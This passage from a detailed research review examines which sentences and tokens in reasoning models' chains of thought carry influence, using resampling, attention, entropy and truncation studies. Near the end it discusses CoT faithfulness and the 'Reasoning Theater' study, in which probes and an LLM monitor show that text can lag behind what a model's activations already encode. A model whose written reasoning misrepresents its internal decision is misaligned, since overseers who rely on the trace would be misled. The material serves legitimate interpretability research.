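Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512, the gap between the two kinds was about 10 percentage points and significant (p = 0.02). In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among those 512, so the comparison group had to include some of them, which probably made the gap smaller.

This is weak evidence for a specialised mechanism. The difference became clear only after the researchers had disabled more than a quarter of the model, which did serious damage whichever heads they chose. The result also reveals little about the 16 heads that supply most of the scores, because they are a small part of the 512.

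#### The effect of position

A sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score in two ways. Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so each sentence receives less attention when there are more sentences to attend to, which lowers the scores of late sentences. For example, two prominent sentences early in a trace might each get half of a head's attention, while ten later on might each get a tenth. But sentences also attend more to nearby text, and a late sentence is never far from the text that follows it, which raises its score.

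Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to think that the two effects cancel out. Exploratory checks did not overturn any of their findings, so they made no correction for position beyond leaving out the closest pairs.

### Attention suppression

For the third method, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence, i, in every head and layer. The effect on a later sentence, j, is the change in the model's predictions for its tokens:

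effect of i on j = average over the tokens t in j of ln D_KL [ p_t with i blocked ‖ p_t normally ]

Here p_t is the model's distribution for token t. Because the formula averages logarithms, a small change in every token can produce a higher score than a large change in one. For example, a sentence with two tokens whose divergences are 1 and 0.0001 gets the same score as one whose two tokens each have a divergence of 0.01. Two tokens at 0.02 each would score higher, although their total divergence is far smaller than that of the first pair. If a sentence copies one important number and is otherwise predictable, the formula may understate how much the sentence depends on the source of that number.

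In the trace about bits, the method finds two sets of links between sentences. One set runs from the decision to recheck the first answer (sentence 12) to the conflicting result of 19 (sentence 43) and the explanation based on leading zeros (sentence 66). It also includes a link from sentence 43 to the question of why the two answers differ (sentence 65). The other set connects the calculated value 419,430 (sentence 32) to the decision to check the conversion (sentence 46) and to the confirmation (sentence 59).

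These links make sense, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The first 74 sentences contain 2,701 pairs, and a reader looking for high values among that many can probably find some that fit a story. Sentence 12 doesn't contain the number 20, which the model states just before it. The stored states of sentence 12 may carry that number forward, or the link may reflect something else the two sentences share.

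### How closely the methods agree

If all three methods detect the same anchors, their scores should correlate. Bogdan and colleagues calculated rank correlations within each trace and averaged them.

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
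| Receiver-head score and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression effect on later sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is consistent but modest. Suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. A correlation of 0.20 means that one set of ranks accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%.

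Bogdan and colleagues regard these correlations as substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different things. The closer match between nearby sentences fits that explanation, since suppression is meant to measure direct effects and resampling measures total effects. But both measures may be higher for neighbouring sentences in general, which would produce some correlation even if the two methods identified different sentences as unusually important. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues state that black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences. The correlations support the weaker claim that the methods agree more often than chance.

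Suppression also may not fully describe the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues compared it with their deletion method, which uses only the probability of the written text. Suppression is measured with KL divergence, which also includes changes in the probabilities of words the model did not write. On GSM8K, the deletion method scored 15% to 30% better in a test that perturbs the trace and tracks the model's response. The test may favour deletion because the two work in similar ways.

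### Sampling noise and backup routes

Chance alone produces some apparent anchors. If the true success rate is 50%, the difference between two estimates, each from 100 rollouts, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In a trace of 144 sentences where no sentence affected the outcome, about seven would appear to shift the success rate by 14 points or more.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, at each token with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at each sentence with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They drew 200 samples at each point, and 1,000 for two of the questions. As the samples accumulated, most of the small fluctuations disappeared. The remaining curve stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with sudden changes at a few forking points. The noise shrank roughly with the inverse square root of the number of samples,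 as it should if the fluctuations come from sampling and not from the model's sensitivity to every step.

This is some of the best evidence for the view, because it shows that the sharp changes remain when the noise is gone. It also casts doubt on small shifts in studies with fewer rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues developed a way to use fewer samples, by detecting the sudden changes and averaging over neighbouring points between them. For the reasoning model, 30 samples with this averaging were as accurate as about 93 without it, but the method gave no advantage at the largest forks. The reasoning model's continuations were also at most 1,536 tokens long, much shorter than many traces.

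Noise probably doesn't explain why planning sentences score higher than calculations in *Thought Anchors*. The scores are KL divergences, which can't be negative, so random error tends to raise them. The error is greatest when few replacement sentences pass the filter, which happens more often with calculations, so noise should raise the scores of calculations more than those of plans.

Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a later step may have several sufficient causes, a problem that more samples would not solve. Suppose that in the trace about bits, the model would reach the correct answer of 19 either by converting the number to decimal or by writing its first digit in binary, and that it always tried one when it did not try the other. Replacing either plan would then leave the answer unchanged, so both would score zero even though the answer depends on having one of them. The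 researchers also did not study error correction separately, and reasoning models correct themselves often enough that a harmful sentence may not change the final answer.

Some influences build up across a trace instead of coming from an anchor sentence. When Macar and colleagues moved parts of a trace written with a hint into a prompt without the hint, the share of answers that followed the hint rose gradually as they included more of the trace. They report no single pivot point in their slides.

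### Other models and subjects

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. Plans and expressions of doubt again had more influence than calculations and recalled facts. The model also had receiver heads, which favoured the same types of sentence, although the differences were clearer with the top 64 heads than with the top 16. They did not repeat the suppression analysis. Both models learned from R1's outputs and solved the same mathematics problems, so the agreement does not show that the pattern is general.

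The results were different for legal reasoning. In a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz asked models to judge invented criminal cases and resampled traces for 18 cases in which the verdict varied. Some sentences changed the verdict far more than others, but in Llama 70B the influential sentences were generally statements of fact rather than plans or doubts. This is likely because a verdict depends on which evidence the model weighs, while solving a mathematics problem depends more on choosing a method. If so, many kinds of reasoning may have anchors, but the type of sentence that acts as an anchor may vary.

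JeaniceK and colleagues also found a weak correlation (0.23) between the attention a sentence received and its effect on the verdict. Most attention went to recent sentences. When they deleted sentences and measured the effect on later ones, the strongest effects were usually on the next sentence, and some of the long-range links joined sentences that repeated the same phrases. The sentences identified by each method seldom overlapped, though the team used different models for different methods and did not test the overlap formally. They found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31. Bogdan and colleagues had found no such concentration in later layers when they tested the same model on mathematics.

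### Sentences that a trace can lose

Importance can also be defined by which sentences can be removed from a finished trace. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, applied this definition to correct traces from five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They removed sentences that gave the answer away and kept only the text up to the point where the model could first answer reliably. Then they tried removing the remaining sentences one at a time, starting with those that had the least measured influence on later text. They made a removal permanent only if the model still gave the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained reasonably probable.

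On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and the problems. This supports the idea that a minority of sentences can sustain the answer. But removing sentences in random order left nearly as few, 22% to 33%. Most sentences seem dispensable regardless of the order in which they are removed, and a trace may contain several different sets of sentences that are each enough to sustain the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and chose which sentences to remove, 31% to 43% remained, so by this test it judged importance worse than chance.

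The models' activations contained more information about importance than the words did. Probes that read a sentence's activations distinguished important sentences from removable ones at least 80% of the time, compared with at most about 60% for Gemini, which read the words. Since information only moves forward through a trace, the probes relied on activations computed before the model had used the sentence.

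Nikankin and colleagues found little correlation between a sentence's importance and its type or position. This seems to conflict with the prominence of planning in *Thought Anchors*, but a sentence can be important under one paper's definition and not the other's. Once a trace contains the number 419,430, the model may no longer need the sentence that proposed converting to decimal. Removing that sentence from the finished trace might leave the answer at 19, even though the model would probably have answered 20 if it had never written the sentence.

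## The case that information runs through a few tokens

Resampling identifies sentences that change the course of a trace, but not where later tokens get their information. Other studies examine this by following attention from token to token. According to these studies, a minority of tokens collect information from earlier text and pass it to later tokens, while the rest mostly complete phrases.

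Measuring attention takes far less compute than resampling, because one forward pass over a finished trace gives the attention between every pair of tokens. But a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect.

### Two measures of attention

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues analysed responses to GSM8K problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training. They calculated how far back each attention head reaches on average, weighting each distance by the attention it receives. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest reach local and the 30% with the longest reach global, and averaged the attention matrices within each group.

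From the local heads, they calculated the windowed average attention distance (WAAD) of each token t:

WAAD(t) = sum over earlier tokens s of [local attention from t to s] × min(t − s, 10)

Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.7 to the token before it, 0.2 to the token three places back and 0.1 to one 40 places back. With distances limited to 10, its WAAD is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.3. Without the limit, the distant token would raise the result to 5.3.

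They used the global heads to calculate each token's future attention influence (FAI), the average attention that the token receives from later tokens. This is a column average of the attention matrix, like the one in the pen example but for single tokens.

WAAD follows a sawtooth pattern. Within a stock phrase such as "by the way", the local heads attend mostly to the preceding word, and at the start of a new phrase they attend further back. A token with high FAI often appears there or just after, and later tokens keep attending to it. Li and colleagues call this the "preplan-and-anchor" rhythm and checked it on 70 problems.

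| Measure | By chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy at WAAD peaks | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | 36.9% | 52.5% |
| Receiver-head peaks that are also FAI peaks | 22.4% | 60.8% |

The rhythm is only a tendency. Almost half of the FAI peaks did not follow a WAAD peak, and more than a third would have followed one by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 40% and 30%. The match with receiver heads is closer, but the two groups can share heads, which would produce some agreement.

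The measures also highlight different content. Li and colleagues found that tokens with high FAI typically hold intermediate results, whereas the receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* favoured plans and doubts and gave calculations little attention. The base model's short solutions to easy problems contain few doubts, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changing one token

To test whether FAI identifies influential tokens, Li and colleagues replaced one token at a time with another of the model's most probable choices at that position. The model then continued from there, always taking the most probable next token. They compared the new continuation with the original by dividing the number of content words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either.

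This overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-FAI tokens. It was lower for the high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials, equivalent to 61 of the 70 problems. The difference is consistent in direction but modest in size. Even changing a low-FAI token altered more than a third of the content words on average.

One problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model's answer begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days", where "much" has high FAI. When the researchers replaced "much" with "many", the model counted packs of four instead of finding the price of one yogurt, but still reached $75. When they replaced it with "long", the model worked out how many days $50 worth of yogurt would last. When they replaced the low-FAI word "over" with "in", the rest of the answer stayed the same.

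A reader could have predicted these results without looking at attention, since "how long" changes the question and "in 30 days" means the same as "over 30 days". The test therefore shows that FAI tends to pick out words that affect the output, but not that they do so because later tokens attend to them.

### Forking tokens

The entropy in the first row of the table measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

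In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means one candidate had nearly all the probability. Only 20%, which the researchers call forking tokens, had an entropy above 0.672, close to that of an even choice between two tokens.

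Typical forking tokens connect pieces of reasoning ("wait", "however", "thus", "since") or introduce an assumption ("suppose", "assume"). Tokens with very low entropy tend to complete words, fragments of code or mathematical expressions. Li and colleagues found that WAAD peaks have higher entropy, which fits this division. When the nearest words don't determine what comes next, the model's prediction is less certain and its local heads attend to tokens further back.

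Bigelow and colleagues had used "forking tokens" in a different sense, for tokens that change the likely answer. Finding those requires sampling many continuations. High entropy only shows that the model could have written another token. For example, a model may give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities even though both lead to the same answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of forking tokens by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at forking tokens than elsewhere, where it could turn the text into nonsense. That difference is unsurprising, because a random token in the middle of a number or a word is usually a mistake. The drop in accuracy from lowering the temperature at forking tokens is better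 evidence that the model benefits from having a choice there.

They also trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-8B, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. For Qwen3-32B, it beat training on all tokens by 7.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025, although each exam has only 30 problems. Training on the other 80% of tokens made performance markedly worse. Much of the learning thus seems to happen at forking tokens, but entropy measures uncertainty at one position, so it doesn't show which later tokens use the token chosen there.

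### A graph of attention

FAI counts only direct attention, so it misses a token whose content reaches the answer through several others. Several of the same researchers addressed this with FlowTracer, introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026). FlowTracer treats a response as a graph in which every token is a node. The edge from token i to a later token k has a weight W(i→k), which is the attention from k to i averaged over all the heads in the middle third of the layers.

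Multiplying these weights along each path would give a rough measure of influence, but the weights out of a token can have any sum, so a token can appear to amplify or lose influence only because of how many others attend to it. Many paths also never reach the answer.

FlowTracer therefore gives each token a score h for how much of its influence reaches the answer. The score is 1 for answer tokens. For every other token, the method works backwards from the answer:

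h(i) = sum over later tokens k of W(i→k) × h(k)

It then reweights each edge:

W′(i→k) = W(i→k) × h(k) / h(i)

Suppose a question token q connects to tokens a and b, which both connect to the answer. The weights are in the second column of the table. Token a has a score of 0.5 and b has a score of 0.1, so h(q) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

| Edge | Attention weight W | New weight W′ |
|---|---|---|
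| q → a | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.34 ≈ 0.88 |
| q → b | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.34 ≈ 0.12 |
| a → answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| b → answer | 0.1 | 1 |

Token a carries 88% of the flow from q, compared with 60% by attention weight alone, because little of what b receives goes any further. The new weights out of each token sum to 1, so no flow is lost.

In the last step, FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and sends it through the graph. A token's throughput is the flow that enters it plus the flow that leaves it. For a token between the question and the answer, the two amounts are equal.

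The reweighting also discards the overall scale of the weights. If the weights from a and b to the answer were 100 times smaller, at 0.005 and 0.001, token a would still carry 88% of the flow. FlowTracer can therefore rank tokens, but it can't show how strongly the answer depends on them together.

### Masking high-flow tokens

To test the ranking, Dong and colleagues sampled 500 GSM8K problems and cut off the model's response to each at a random point. They chose 20% of the tokens before the cut, blocked attention to them, and had the model write the rest of the response again.

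| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Answer switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| 20% at random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Masking high-flow tokens changed the answer three times as often as masking low-flow tokens, with random tokens in between, so the ranking contains information about which tokens the model needs. But a correct answer that changes must become wrong, so most of the changes in the first column replaced one wrong answer with another. The second column is easier to interpret and shows a sharper contrast between high-flow and low-flow tokens.

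The text generated after masking suggests that masking often damages the model's ability to continue at all. In one example, Tim cycles 400 miles a week at 25 mph, and the correct answer is 16 hours. After high-flow tokens were masked, the model wrote that he "rides 25 times every day" and gave an answer of 3 miles. After low-flow tokens were masked, it finished the problem normally. If the model had lost only one intermediate result, it might have tried to find it again or made a specific error. Instead, it lost track of the whole problem, which might also happen if masking removed something it needs for writing in general. Masked input is also unnatural, because such gaps never occur in ordinary use.

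### Why punctuation carries so much flow

Many of the high-flow tokens have little meaning of their own. Dong and colleagues found that they are typically punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Li and colleagues also found that commas, full stops and line breaks attract extra attention across many layers and heads.

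This is less strange if a word and its stored state are separate. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, the English meaning a reader takes from them. A token's stored state can contain more information than the token itself, so the state stored at a full stop could include a summary of the sentence. Both teams similarly propose that models regularly gather information at punctuation and pass it on from there. If they are right, a sentence that works as a thought anchor might exert much of its influence through the full stop at its end.

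Each use of a variable name such as "x" refers to the same quantity, so it makes sense for the model to retrieve what it has already established from earlier uses. But Dong and colleagues found the same chain for the word "the", with each use drawing on earlier ones and passing flow to later ones. Different uses of "the" have no common referent, so some heads may simply link identical tokens.

Punctuation may also attract attention without supplying anything. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to bring in must still put its weight somewhere. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues describes the first tokens of a text as "attention sinks" that take this spare weight, and punctuation could do the same later in the text. FlowTracer would count this attention as flow.

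The masking test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model might become incoherent from losing either its summaries or its sinks. Masking high-flow and low-flow punctuation separately would be more informative. Researchers could also copy the activations of a full stop from one problem into another, as Kudo and colleagues did with equations, and check whether the answer changes to match the copied content.

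### Training on selected tokens

Both teams used their scores in reinforcement learning, multiplying the credit given to the top-scoring 40% of tokens in each response by 1.5. Li and colleagues' most successful version also moved some credit from a high-FAI token to the token that introduces it. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with responses of at most about 1,000 tokens.

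| Tokens with extra credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Random 40% | 39.6% |
| Highest entropy | 40.1% |
| WAAD and FAI combined | 43.2% |
| FlowTracer | 43.4% |

Selecting tokens at random gave almost no benefit, so the scores pick out tokens useful for training. Giving extra credit to the lowest-scoring tokens reduced accuracy to 32.5% with WAAD and FAI and to 37.8% with FlowTracer.

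Tracing whole paths added little here. Dong and colleagues report a larger advantage over the earlier attention method, but they compared FlowTracer with a weaker version of that method, which scored 41.3%. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, FlowTracer raised the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base from 44.8% to 48.6%, compared with 47.3% for WAAD and FAI combined. Following paths may therefore help more when responses are longer.

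The results also fit poorly with the idea that only a few tokens matter. Selecting 20% of tokens gave an accuracy of 40.6% with WAAD and FAI and 40.1% with FlowTracer, much lower than when selecting 40% of tokens. When Dong and colleagues used the flow values as weights, so that a handful of tokens dominated, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

Most of the benefit came from delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters raised the 4B model's accuracy from 37.1% to 38.8%. Giving it only to words and other tokens with content raised accuracy to 37.6%, and the full method raised it to 39.4%. This doesn't prove that delimiters carry information, because the extra credit also changes when the model ends a step, and better-divided steps could improve accuracy by themselves.

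### Attention weights and influence

Researchers were arguing over attention as evidence before reasoning models existed. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the main findings from that debate. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues separated the attention weight from the value vector it multiplies, since a large weight on a very small vector moves little information. FAI and FlowTracer use only the attention weights.

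Both methods also average over heads, which can hide a specialised head. If one head in 100 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.009. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) instead adds up the attention that each step receives from later steps and takes the largest value from any head in any layer. Most of its high-scoring steps were planning or self-checking, which is closer to the findings for receiver heads than to those for FAI, where intermediate results stood out. The drawback of using the maximum is that one unusual head can determine the score.

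The choice of heads affected Li and colleagues' training results. Their combined method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 37.1% to 39.2% when it used the selected groups of heads, but lowered it to 36.5% when it averaged all heads together.

Training results also depended on the choice of layers. They were best with attention from the middle third, but the tendency of FAI peaks to follow WAAD peaks was weakest there and strongest in the top third. If this rhythm explained the gains, attention from the top third should have produced the best results.

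Averaging over layers also creates paths that information could not take. Suppose token A attends to the question only at layer 20, and the answer attends to A only at layer 12. The information A receives at layer 20 can't reach the answer through attention at layer 12, because information only moves up through the layers. The averaged graph still contains a path from the question through A to the answer.

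FlowTracer also leaves out the other way information moves between steps, which is through the written text. When the model computes a result at an equals sign and writes it as a digit, the result passes to the next position, but the graph has no edge for this. The graph records only the digit's attention to the equals sign, which may be small.

Wei and colleagues separate three levels at which one step can affect another: inside the model, across the traces it might have written, and within one particular trace. FlowTracer's graph is meant to describe the first level, but its masking test measures what happens when the model writes new text. Success in that test supports the ranking of tokens but doesn't confirm the paths between them. Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues use attention to find tokens that deserve more credit, and neither team presents it as a full explanation of the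 reasoning.

### Where failing traces lose earlier text

Xu and colleagues try to measure influence more closely by combining attention with gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's loss on a token would change if an attention weight changed slightly. The loss is lower when the token is more probable. Their method, Step-Saliency, multiplies each weight by its gradient, ignores the sign and averages over heads. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 therefore scores higher (0.10) than a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1 (0.06). The method then scales these scores and averages them over all the tokens in each pair of steps, which produces a map of how much each step and the final answer draw on the question and on earlier steps.

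The researchers compared correct and incorrect traces for the same questions and found two differences:

- In the lowest layers, incorrect traces drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and little on the question or early steps. Xu and colleagues call this Shallow Lock-in.
- In the highest layers, the influence of the trace faded in all cases but faster in incorrect ones. The final answer then drew mostly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay.

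Using the same questions rules out some differences in difficulty, but incorrect traces may also be longer, and a longer trace leaves less attention for each early step. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes. Because the method ignores the sign, it doesn't distinguish a step that made a token less likely from one that supported it.

A repair called StepFlow tests whether these patterns contribute to errors. In the lowest quarter of the layers, it keeps a minimum share of attention, usually 15%, on the question while the model reasons and on the trace while the model writes the answer. If the question receives only 5%, StepFlow triples the question's attention weights and lowers those of the trace tokens by the same total. In the highest quarter, it averages the value vectors of each finished step and adds 6% of that average to the activations of the next step's first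 token.

| Model and test | Without StepFlow | With StepFlow |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (medium effort), LiveCodeBench programming problems | 70.0% | 79.5% |

StepFlow makes the model about a third slower. Using the same extra computation for longer traces raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average on the two AIME exams from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%.

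The errors that StepFlow corrected fit the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues classified the original errors in the AIME problems that the model solved only with StepFlow, and 72% involved forgetting a premise or failing to carry a result forward. In one problem, the model correctly derived the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ, then dropped the second when adding up. With StepFlow, it combined them into −432 sin θ and reached the right answer. Only 10% to 14% of the corrected errors came from a wrong formula or approach. In one problem with this kind of error that the model still failed with StepFlow, it carried its false premise forward more reliably.

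Some of StepFlow's benefit does not depend on where the steps begin and end. On GPQA-Diamond, it kept between a sixth and a third of its gain, depending on the model, when the step boundaries were placed randomly. Applying the repairs to wider bands of layers reduced the gain, but those bands always included the original layers, so this doesn't show that the repairs would fail in other layers. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the patterns and the improvement suggestive. Still, an intervention that improves accuracy is stronger evidence than masking that lowers it, since almost any serious damage to a model lowers accuracy.

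### How the answer draws on the trace

Zhang and colleagues had already seen attention move forward through the trace as distilled R1 models write their answers. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied this movement in three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each answer token, they averaged the positions in the trace, weighting each position by the attention the token gives it. If half of the attention goes to a point 20% of the way through the trace and half to a point 60% of the way through, the average is 40%.

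In correct solutions to GSM8K problems, this point usually moved steadily from the beginning of the trace to the end. Attention from the answer also returned repeatedly to a few places, such as the problem's conditions, the plan and the conclusion. In incorrect solutions, attention was usually more scattered.

Three people judged 200 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and agreed on 197. They found the orderly pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones. In a second set, they found it in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. The association is strong, but the pattern may result from a good trace instead of helping to produce a good answer. If the trace contains a clear solution, an answer that restates it in order will naturally draw on the trace in order, while a confused trace has no clear order to follow.

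In one contrary case, the trace reached the correct result after many interruptions with "wait", but attention from the answer was spread widely over the trace and the final answer was wrong. Since the correct result was available in the trace, the failure seems to have happened when the model wrote the answer.

Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage the orderly pattern. They took the average activations from correct solutions with orderly attention, subtracted the average from incorrect solutions with scattered attention, and added the difference to the model's activations during generation. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by up to 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The same technique reached 87.5% when solutions weren't selected by their attention, so the selection added only 0.9 points. Even those 0.9 points may not come from the way the answer draws on the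 trace, because the technique changes activations in general.

The pattern was less regular on the harder MATH-500 problems, where traces are longer and contain more reconsideration. Chen and colleagues studied only quantitative questions and left open whether the pattern occurs in other subjects. *FROST* (2026) also found uneven attention in Phi-4-Reasoning, though only in a single GSM8K example. In layers 30 and 40, the marker that ends the trace gave most of its attention to a few parts of the reasoning.

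Some tasks may have no small set of essential tokens. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) used causal tracing, which measures how much the correct answer depends on the activations of each token at each layer. In models that wrote out their reasoning, no particular tokens stood out in comparison and sorting tasks. When the model had to follow one relation and then another, the answer depended on a clear sequence of tokens. A chain of relations fails if one relation is missing, whereas a sorting task may let the model recover the same information from many places.

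## The case that the answer is often settled before the trace ends

If a small part of a trace carries most of the information, a model may have all it needs for its answer long before the trace ends. On this view, the text after that point leaves the answer unchanged. On easy questions this may be true of the whole trace, because the model could have given the same answer at once.

The usual test is to cut off a trace at different points and make the model answer. This understates how much plans contribute, but it can show when the answer stops changing.

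### Cutting traces short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter chat model answer multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave after the full trace.

On three sets of school-level science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers forced partway through seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the trace. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, came second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the trace, but the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

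Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. To control difficulty, Lanham and colleagues used sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Traces changed the answer less often when the sum was easier or the model was larger, presumably because a model that can already answer has less use for a trace. Replacing the trace with dots of similar length did not improve accuracy, so the extra forward passes alone do not explain why traces helped where they did.

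These traces averaged four sentences and came from models not specially trained to reason. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four Qwen3 reasoning models and on gpt-oss-20b at two levels of effort. The table gives the range across these six settings.

| Task | Traces in which the forced answer never changed | Tokens after the last change, where there was one |
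|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |

Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, according to the study's headline figure. This average includes tool choice, where the model hardly ever changed its answer. On the mathematics problems, it did so in about 80% of traces. Part of this difference comes from the answer format, because a guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time, while a guessed number rarely does.

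Forced answers are also unstable. About three times per trace on the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. When Datta and colleagues ignored these brief changes, the share of multiple-choice traces with no change rose to between 59% and 73%.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. When a forecasting model was forced to answer without a trace, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of test questions. Reasoning before answering improved the results by only 1.9 percentage points and mostly made the model more confident in the leading answer.

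### Comparing activations with the text

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, which may then guess. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, therefore compared forced answers with two methods that leave the trace alone. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond and on the easier MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mainly require recall. Both sets have four options per question. At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

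- A probe read the model's activations for the text so far.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model was leaning towards, or replied "N/A" if the text did not reveal one. Its instructions told it not to solve the question.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe that read one token at a time averaged 32% for R1 on MMLU-Redux, little better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when combining them, averaged 88%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28%. Information about the answer therefore seems to be located at particular tokens, and no single token's activations reliably contain it.

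On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if working towards an answer it could already give with confidence.

To quantify this, they divided each trace into 20 equal parts and fitted a smooth curve to the accuracy of each method. They then measured the difference between the slopes of two curves and averaged it over the trace.

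| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because this measure compares slopes, it misses a constant lead. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 40% to 90% over a trace, while the monitor's rises in a straight line from 20% to 70%. The measure is then zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. R1's score of 0.012 means that its activations and text became more informative at nearly the same rate, but the text may still have revealed less than the activations contained.

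The gap at the start is also wider because the monitor's instructions were to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and a trace that is still restating the question contains no answer to report. A forced answer at the same point can draw on everything the model learned in training. High early accuracy therefore shows that the question is easy for the model, but not that the model would ignore a good reason to change its answer later in the trace. In one of the study's examples, the probe first favoured the output that a line of code gives in Python 2, but both the trace and the probe switched after the model identified the question as being about Python 3.

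Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes' average accuracy fell to 68% for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b, so they may have missed some early information there. But forced answers, which need no training, produced the same contrast between the two datasets.

#### Model size

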